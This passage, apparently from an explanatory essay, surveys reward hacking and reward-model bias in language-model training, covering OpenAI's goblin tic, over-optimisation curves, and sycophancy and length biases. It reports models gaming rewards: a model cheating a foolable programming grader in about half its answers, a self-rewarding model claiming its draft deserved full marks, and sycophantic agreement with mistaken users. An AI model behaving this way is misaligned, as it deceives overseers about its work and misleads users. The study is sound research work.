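| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four draws, selection mostly replaces B with A, and quality improves. With more draws, C appears more often and is selected over A. From 19 draws onwards, the selected answers are worse on average than a single unselected one, so this also counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

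Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has the same end point. As the penalty shrinks, average quality tends to 0.4, the quality of C. Getting there takes much more pressure, because the exponential formula depends on the size of C's lead, which is only 0.02 points. C only becomes as common as A when k reaches about 160, whereas in best-of-N C wins more than half the time with 35 or more draws. A drift penalty therefore protects quite well against a bad answer with a tiny lead, but poorly against one with a large lead.

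The misleading 40% could come from reward-model error, if the raters were indifferent to the formatting, or from an approval gap, if they liked it. With the same probabilities and scores, C wins in either case, so a rise in formatting during training is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full history of an emergent trait in its commercial models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company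 did not find this especially alarming at the time.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and points out that finding one takes repeated observations. As OpenAI says, a single "little goblin" may be charming, but a reward that scores one answer at a time gives the thousandth use as much credit as the first.

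OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that creature words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. The system prompt for this personality (the standing instructions that precede a user's messages) described a playful and wise mentor and included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

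The prompt explains some of this, since a model told to be playful will use more playful words. But the habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used its coding tool, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

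This comes close to directly checking the theorem's condition for weak pressure, which is that answers with the trait score higher on average than answers without it. Such evidence is scarce for other tics. Wu and colleagues discuss research on words that language models overuse in scientific abstracts, and conclude that preference training plausibly contributed but that the mechanism is unsettled. Outside researchers can usually study only the finished model's words, while OpenAI could look up how its own reward had scored its model's words.

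### How the habit spread beyond its reward

A third of the goblins appeared outside the Nerdy personality, where this reward did not apply. The theorem does not account for them because it treats each prompt separately, so a reward for one prompt does not affect the answers to another. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training that changes its style in one setting may also change it elsewhere.

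OpenAI tracked the mentions during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The company concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of transfer in a controlled experiment motivated by the goblin case. They trained small open models on answers containing the word "goblin", always under one system prompt, and then measured how often the word appeared under other system prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B used the word in 60% of its answers under that prompt and 51% under the others, a gap of 9 percentage points. After training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which resembles Nerdy, the gap was 62 points,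 so most of the habit did not transfer to other prompts.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays without special instructions. They think this persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona would then change the default persona too, and the new habit would spread. To test this, they measured how far the model's internal activations under each prompt were from its activations with no system prompt. Across 120 trained models and four behaviours, habits learned under more distant prompts stayed more local, with average correlations of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

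The Playful Mentor result need not contradict OpenAI's, because Zhao and colleagues report a gap in percentage points, while OpenAI reports relative growth. If the rate of goblin mentions rose from 10% to 30% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.1% to 0.3% elsewhere, both rates would triple, but the goblins would still be heavily concentrated under Nerdy, as they were in ChatGPT.

Earlier training can also make a habit harder to contain. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then again with one, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Earlier training on a different habit often had some effect too. A company that trains its models in many stages therefore can't rely on a single-stage test to show that a style will stay within one personality.

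These goblin models learned from examples that contained the word, so they show how a habit spreads to other contexts but not how a reward first selects it. Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems with a grader it could fool. The model cheated in about 50% of its responses under the training prompt and about 54% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating, so a habit selected by a reward can evidently spread too.

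In the same experiment, an ordinary drift penalty eliminated the cheating but also most of the improvement in accuracy, because it also limited useful changes. Zhao and colleagues had more success when they penalised changes to the model's behaviour when it had no system prompt. Cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tested, and most of the improvement in accuracy remained. A similar penalty on the goblin-trained Llama model cut mentions under other prompts from 51% to 6%.

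### Recycled outputs

The habit of mentioning goblins could also spread through the training data. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention a creature, so the model mentions creatures more often. Some of its outputs then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns the habit again by imitation. When OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

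Training a model on a fair sample of its own outputs should not, on average, change how often it mentions goblins. The rate rises if developers keep the outputs with the highest rewards, which is best-of-N selection again, or if they use answers written under the Nerdy prompt as examples for ordinary conversations. OpenAI does not say how it chose the recycled examples, so it is hard to estimate how much the loop contributed.

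Recycling also weakens the drift penalty. If the output of one round of training becomes the starting point for the next, the penalty starts again from zero, so small changes in each round can add up to a large one. In the compliment example, five rounds at k = 1 raise the share from 10% to 46%, exactly as one round at k = 5 would.

The model being trained can also be the judge. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, asked a small Qwen model to rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9, without giving it any criteria, and used the rating as the reward. All 60 training runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each ended up somewhat different. One model became a Party loyalist, another wrote hyphenated word salad, and another learned to say that its draft deserved full marks. Because each model rated its own answers, any change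 in how it rated them also changed what it was rewarded for next.

Zhong calls this a toy project and did not test most of the design choices. Still, nobody had specified any of these personas, and identical starting conditions did not determine which one appeared. In such a loop, small chance differences early in training may determine which trait grows. If so, there may be no very interesting reason why the trait was goblins rather than some other creature.

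### What OpenAI designed and what emerged

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention six named creatures or any others unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the words in Codex but doesn't change what the model has learned.

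OpenAI prompted the model to be playful under Nerdy and built a reward to encourage it, so the playful tone is intended optimisation. The creatures emerged without being designed, and OpenAI says that it rewarded them unknowingly. The history supports this, since the company needed two investigations to find the cause and then removed the reward.

It is less clear whether the goblins were reward hacking. Under Nerdy, a goblin might be just the kind of playful language that the reward was meant to encourage, and a developer who saw a single example might have approved of it. The frequency is easier to call unwanted. The goblins in ordinary conversations are hard to classify for a different reason, which is that the Nerdy reward never scored them. They were a side effect of what the model had learned elsewhere, and OpenAI describes no reward that encouraged them there.

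The online essay *the goblins are the paperclips* calls the episode the cleanest evidence for the mechanics behind the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a machine told to maximise paperclips pursues that goal in a way nobody intended. The episode does show that optimisation can select for an unintended correlate of a reward and that the resulting trait can spread. But it doesn't show that a model was pursuing a goal, since selection alone could have produced the same increase.

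OpenAI's account also leaves several steps unproved. The blog post *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* criticises the account for giving no absolute rates or confidence intervals, and for not separating the effects of the prompt, the reward, the recycled data and users who imitate the model. Without absolute rates, a rise of 175% could mean that goblins went from very rare to slightly less rare. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which creature words had an advantage. It does not measure the size of that advantage, which determines how quickly a trait spreads.

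OpenAI does not report training the same model again without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most informative experiment, though an expensive one. Without that test, the parallel rise with and without the Nerdy prompt could have had a common cause, such as creature words in data that both settings shared. OpenAI also concedes that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. That would be consistent with the explanation, since a reward can only amplify a habit that the model already has, but it does not explain why the model first mentioned goblins.

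OpenAI does not explain why the reward favoured creatures, so it is unclear whether the goblins came from an error in the reward model or from people who liked goblins in nerdy answers.

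## When the reward model misreads its raters

One way to find out would be to show people pairs of nerdy answers that differ only in whether they mention a goblin. If people preferred the answers without goblins, the goblins came from reward-model error. OpenAI does not describe such a test, but other researchers have run similar ones on more common faults.

### Answers that differ in one feature

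Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of machine prose: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. These features are hard to isolate in ordinary answers. A longer answer often contains more facts as well as more padding, so a preference for it is weak evidence that length itself is preferred. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

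The researchers tested 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were about research on language technology. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons. They also used three general language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) as judges.

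On average, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was about 15% for list structure, which people and reward models both favoured, but over 50% for vagueness and jargon, which is no better than chance. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%.

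For sycophancy, by contrast, people chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models scored it higher slightly less often. The models' scores still conflicted with the majority's choice on 40.6% of the pairs, because people and models often favoured flattery in different answers. A reward model can therefore match how often people prefer a trait overall and still mispredict which answers they prefer it in.

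The majority vote of three raters is only a rough standard for judging a reward model. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will favour the other about 35% of the time, and a reward model that predicted the public's preference perfectly would be marked wrong in those cases. Judging from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, leaving out pairs with no clear majority. Some of the conflict between reward model and raters over those two features is therefore probably noise.

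Noise is a weaker explanation for the conflict over vagueness, because all three judges agreed on about 57% of pairs. But the judges were the researchers, because the questions required expertise. They had chosen such questions because preferring vague answers to them would be a clear flaw. Their verdicts may be closer to expert judgments of quality than to the approval of ordinary raters. The conflict could therefore partly reflect a gap between approval and quality, as well as reward-model error.

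The language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, much more often than the reward models did. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these judges would be training for flattery that the people in this test did not especially want. If the developer also used the judge to evaluate the finished model, the extra flattery would look like an improvement.

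### Features that accompany good answers

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, which cannot isolate the effect of every feature of an answer on raters' choices. Suppose raters choose accurate answers, and accurate answers tend to use technical terms. A reward model that gives higher scores to answers with technical terms will then predict many choices correctly, even if the raters have no preference for the terms themselves.

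Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data and found that when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. Yet most people chose the answer without jargon when jargon was the main difference between the two. The original raters may have valued something else that accompanied the jargon, and jargon may also have been more noticeable when little else differed.

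The researchers also measured how strongly each feature correlated with preference in the rewritten pairs. On average, people slightly disliked the five features (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model moderately favoured them (+0.36).

Length bias has the longest history of these errors. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on rewards learned from three sets of comparisons. In one set, WebGPT, raters comparing long answers to questions chose the longer one in 55.7% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this slight preference justifies scoring the longer answer only about 0.23 points higher. But among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average, so length could account for about half of the variation in score. Reinforcement learning then increased the average answer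 length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or word fragments).

To see how much of the improvement in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. Within these bands, only 2% of the improvement remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, so reward models can learn something besides length.

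Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for closeness to a target length. On WebGPT questions, simulated raters preferred the resulting model's answers to the supervised model's in 56% of cases, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The simulated raters were language models, and a bias towards length may explain part of this result but not all of it. Picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model produced longer text than the length-only training did, but won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

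Raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but this preference came to dominate the reward model because length is easy to learn. When Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's predictions during training, its confidence stayed close to zero on most pairs, so it was learning little from them. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, as did nearly all of its confident mistakes. Apparently, a few easy pairs shaped the score and the raters' subtler reasons had little effect on it.

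### Over-optimisation curves

Training also produces answers unlike any that the raters compared. If the longer answer was always better in those comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores for length well after the extra length stops helping readers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and report seeing optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

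Researchers wanted to measure how the harm grows with optimisation, but asking people at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model defined what was preferred, any gap between its scores and a smaller model's had to be the smaller model's error.

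The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gold score closely followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the drift (KL divergence), α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and then tested it successfully with 60,000. For reinforcement learning the best fit was d(α − β log d), which also rises and falls but takes more drift to do so.

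Random error in the score cannot produce this decline by itself. If each score is the answer's true quality plus unrelated noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores two points above average will be only one point better on average. Quality still rises with the score. It can fall only if the relation between score and quality weakens or reverses among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers outside the range the reward model learned from.

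Larger reward models had a smaller β and a higher peak. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same amount of drift whatever the size of the language model being trained. A drift penalty helped only by stopping the model earlier. At any given amount of drift, the gold score was the same with or without it, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

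*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares a model trained on the true reward with one trained on an imperfect substitute. It shows that the effect of the substitute's errors grows exponentially as developers relax the drift penalty. It also helps to explain why combining several reward models reduces the harm.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on how much training can improve the true reward:

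gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ measures how much the true reward varies between answers, K is the permitted drift, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When drift is small, the model has not moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain too little information to justify further drift, which risks over-optimisation.

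The limit grows slowly with data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The result assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, but it applies to any method of learning from the comparisons, so a better reward model could not exceed the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold score that selection could reach. The predicted curve explained about 95–99% of the variation in these peaks, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models. Like the 2022 experiments, these used a model in place of human raters. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a new language model.

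### Unrequested people in pictures

The same decline occurs in image generation, where it is sometimes easier to see. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with a reward model they had built. They monitored the results with PickScore, a separate reward model not used in training. Both scores improved at first, but PickScore levelled off or fell in longer runs.

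By then, the generator was sometimes adding people to scenes whose prompts had not mentioned any, and it drifted towards an anime style unless the prompt asked for realism. Liu and colleagues had noticed that their reward model tended to give higher scores to images with people. Penalties on how far the generator could move delayed these changes but did not remove the incentive for them.

PickScore is only a rough check, since it has biases of its own. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that PickScore gave higher scores to dim, simple images with muted colours, while HPSv2, another reward model trained on human preferences, scored bright, detailed and vivid ones higher. A generator trained on HPSv2 produced pictures that looked too bright and unnaturally colourful. The two reward models may have learned from people with different tastes, but their opposite biases suggest that at least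 one of them exaggerated what its raters liked.

### Retraining on corrected pairs

Once researchers know which feature a reward model overvalues, they can add training examples that count against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the other answer marked as the winner. They retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, mixing in some ordinary comparisons for two of the features.

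Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement was very uneven. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in conflict (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
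| List structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. For sycophancy and list structure, the estimates moved slightly in the wrong direction. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery slightly less often. In the corrected pairs, each feature always counts as a fault, even when raters don't see it as one. This brings the reward model closer to the developer's view of good writing, but it improves predictions about raters only where they share that view.

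### What has changed in newer reward models

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove length bias by curating their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top scorer on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. On school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect solution with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model was more likely to favour the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias, and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a padded correct one.

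In 2023, the concern was that reward models would lead language models to pad their answers. Some of the best reward models may now penalise correct answers for being longer. This reversal is hard to attribute to raters, because there is no sign that people's preference for longer answers reversed over the same period.

Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models penalised doubt. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy in choosing them over incorrect ones fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, which would encourage confident guessing. But the tests judged the reward models by correctness, and people may also prefer confident answers, so the experiment shows a gap between reward and quality without establishing how much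 of it is reward-model error.

The sycophancy test used only questions on which a reward model had given the correct answer the highest score. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. This result is compatible with that of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who tested a more agreeable tone towards people with opinions rather than agreement with a factual mistake.

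The reward models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text in the style of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some. A model could therefore gain reward by writing in a familiar style without giving better answers.

Fein and colleagues tried correcting reward models without retraining them. They compared a model's internal activations for contrasting groups of solutions, such as padded and concise ones, and found the direction in which the two groups differed. They then removed the activations' component in that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases related to length and doubt without a significant loss of general accuracy. But when they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

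The repair did not work for sycophancy. Any change that reduced a reward model's preference for responses that agreed with mistaken users also reduced its preference for responses that agreed with users who were right, or had some other drawback. A reward model has to reward agreement when the user is correct, so there may be no single "sycophancy" component that developers can safely remove.

### What a better reward model would leave

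When a reward model predicts people badly, a better one should help, and the evidence supports this up to a point. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation in the 2022 experiments, and retraining clearly reduced the errors about jargon and vagueness. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that better reward models generally agreed more reliably with an expert model's judgements and withstood more optimisation.

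In the same experiments, one version of the reward model learned only from the expert's numerical scores, not its written feedback. Language models over-optimised against this version within 200 training steps, exploiting its remaining errors. Fresh scores from the expert corrected the reward model, but over-optimisation returned within 200 steps in every later round.

Gao and colleagues' formula implies that repeated correction has diminishing returns. If developers divide a fixed total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model for each, the predicted gold score increases by β · d · log(k). Moving from one round to ten therefore helps as much as moving from ten to a hundred. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

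Even a reward model that predicted every rater's choice would not close the approval gap, because raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues name the absence of this gap as the main limitation of their experiments, in which the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

A reward model that predicted its raters' preferences more accurately would probably still favour attractive faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that several image reward models trained on human preferences tended to give higher scores to images with more attractive faces. Many of these models had started from CLIP, a general model of images and text that had not been trained on preferences, and the researchers concluded that the bias came from the preference training. ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the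 least emphasis on personal taste, was less affected. The researchers think the instructions may be the reason. If so, developers could reduce the bias by changing the question they ask raters.

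## When the reward records what raters like

Chatbot Arena is a good place to study raters' tastes because it has no reward model that could predict those tastes incorrectly. Visitors to the website type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Its operators, who have published as LMSYS, LMArena and Arena, fit the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. This gives each model, rather than each answer, a score, and the operators rank the models by score.

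### How much length and formatting are worth

By August 2024, the ranking looked odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although many people's experience suggested that Claude was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the formula to see whether it was responsible:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s(A) is the strength of the model that wrote answer A. The four z terms compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases. Each γ measures how much the corresponding difference affects the vote. Each z starts as the difference between the two counts divided by their sum, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled these values to make the coefficients comparable.

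The regression can separate strength from style because every model's answers vary in length. The length coefficient rises if models tend to win when their answer is the longer one, but if a model wins just as often with its shorter answers, the regression attributes those wins to the model's strength.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
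| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered far more than formatting. If the rescaling divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. An answer one standard deviation ahead in number of lists would also win, but with less than 51%. Lists look more important when the regression leaves out length, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

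Controlling for style lowered GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

LMSYS calls this evidence observational, because nobody assigned lengths to answers at random. A model that explains its reasoning step by step will write longer answers and may also get more of them right. The regression would then attribute to length some votes that were really for accuracy, and controlling for style would penalise the model for explaining its reasoning. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, where one version was deliberately longer, people usually chose the shorter one. Some of the apparent preference for length in Chatbot Arena is therefore probably a preference for what longer answers contain.

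The length coefficient is also an average over all prompts and voters. Someone who wants a business plan may welcome detail that would annoy someone asking how to boil an egg, and a reward with a fixed bonus for length would encourage padding in both answers. Despite these limits, other leaderboards make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

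### Tone and emojis

LMArena extended its method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. It counted emojis and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the tone of each chatbot's replies into five categories, from very negative to very positive.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of contests and negative ones in 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative, and even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who had asked for negativity with prompts such as "Roast me".

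These win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers. If newer models are both more cheerful and more capable, some of the 64% is due to capability. The regression handles this better because it estimates each model's strength alongside the effect of tone. Positive tone still had a strong effect in the regression, even without the formatting features. But a cheerful answer may also be better in ways the regression does not measure, so the operators again call their analysis observational.

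Controlling for tone and emojis as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta had entered this experimental version of Maverick in Chatbot Arena when it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. The experimental version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who tried the public version soon noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on Chatbot Arena.

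LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and changed its rules. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version dropped from second to fifth when the ranking controlled for length and formatting. The public version later ranked 32nd. Length and formatting therefore explain only a small part of the difference between the two versions. Tone and emojis, which that ranking did not control for, may explain more, and Meta's tuning may also have changed the substance of the answers. The ranks make the difference look larger than it was, because many models had nearly the same score.

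There is no sign that voters' preferences were measured wrongly. If Meta wanted a version that people would vote for, it got one, which makes this a case of intended optimisation. The complaint was mainly about disclosure. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but many users took its rank as evidence about the model they could download.

The ranking does not show how Meta produced the style. A developer could get similar answers by training with a reward model fitted to such votes, fine-tuning on examples, or asking for enthusiasm in the system prompt.

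### Early evidence on sycophancy

Voters can see emojis and decide whether they like them. Agreement is harder to judge, because a mistaken user may think an answer that agrees with them is correct.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user questioned its answers, for example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. To test whether human preferences encouraged this behaviour, the researchers used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used these features in a regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices.

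Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The crowdworkers therefore seem to have liked agreement when other things were equal, but this doesn't mean they preferred it to the truth.

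Sharma and colleagues also selected answers with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Stronger optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. The selected answers were more truthful when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation that the reward model scored. The reward model could apparently identify many truthful answers, but it favoured them less strongly without the request.

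### The mixed-pair bias statistic

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the source of the covariance result, also traces the reward back to the raters' choices. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that it probably does. Some of the model's answers will agree and others will correct the mistake. Only a mixed pair, in which raters compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects, gives direct evidence about whether they prefer agreement.

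The researchers summarise the raters' choices in these pairs with a mixed-pair bias statistic:

B = the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

Here P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and the pairs come from the starting model's answers. B is about 0.4 if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in every mixed pair, and zero if they are evenly split in every pair.

If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly, B equals how much more reward agreeing answers get than corrections, on average. A positive B then means that training under light pressure will increase sycophancy. If the preferences fit the formula only approximately, a positive B still implies this as long as it is large compared with the error.

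B can be negative even when agreement wins most mixed pairs, so counting wins is not enough to find its sign. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so obviously wrong that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs, but B is about −0.09, because the few answers that almost always lose outweigh the many that win slightly more often than they lose.

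In this example, training would reduce agreement only under very light pressure. Once k exceeds about 0.1, agreement becomes more common under the exponential formula, because the obviously wrong answers can hardly become any rarer while the persuasive ones keep becoming more common. A negative B therefore does not guarantee that training will avoid sycophancy under the pressure developers actually use.

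### Whether the raters are to blame

The researchers' evidence is the experiment in which reward models favoured agreement with the user's false belief on roughly 30–40% of prompts; they did not calculate B from human choices. The share was similar for three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested one.

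*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* concludes that the source of sycophancy is the preferences people express, not the way a reward model learns them. Its theorem supports this only in the idealised case where the reward model has unlimited data and can represent any preference, so any bias left in the reward must come from the raters.

The experiment cannot confirm that the same is true in practice, because public reward models have errors of their own. Similar results from three of them could reflect similar preferences among their raters, or a shortcut that reward models learn easily, as many did with length. Some prompts also contained no clear mistake, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

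A better test would show people the same agreeing and correcting answers and calculate B from their choices.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined human choices directly. They used an AI grader to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its judgements matched those of human experts on more than 90% of test cases. They applied it to HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by people in five countries.

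The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Claim in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

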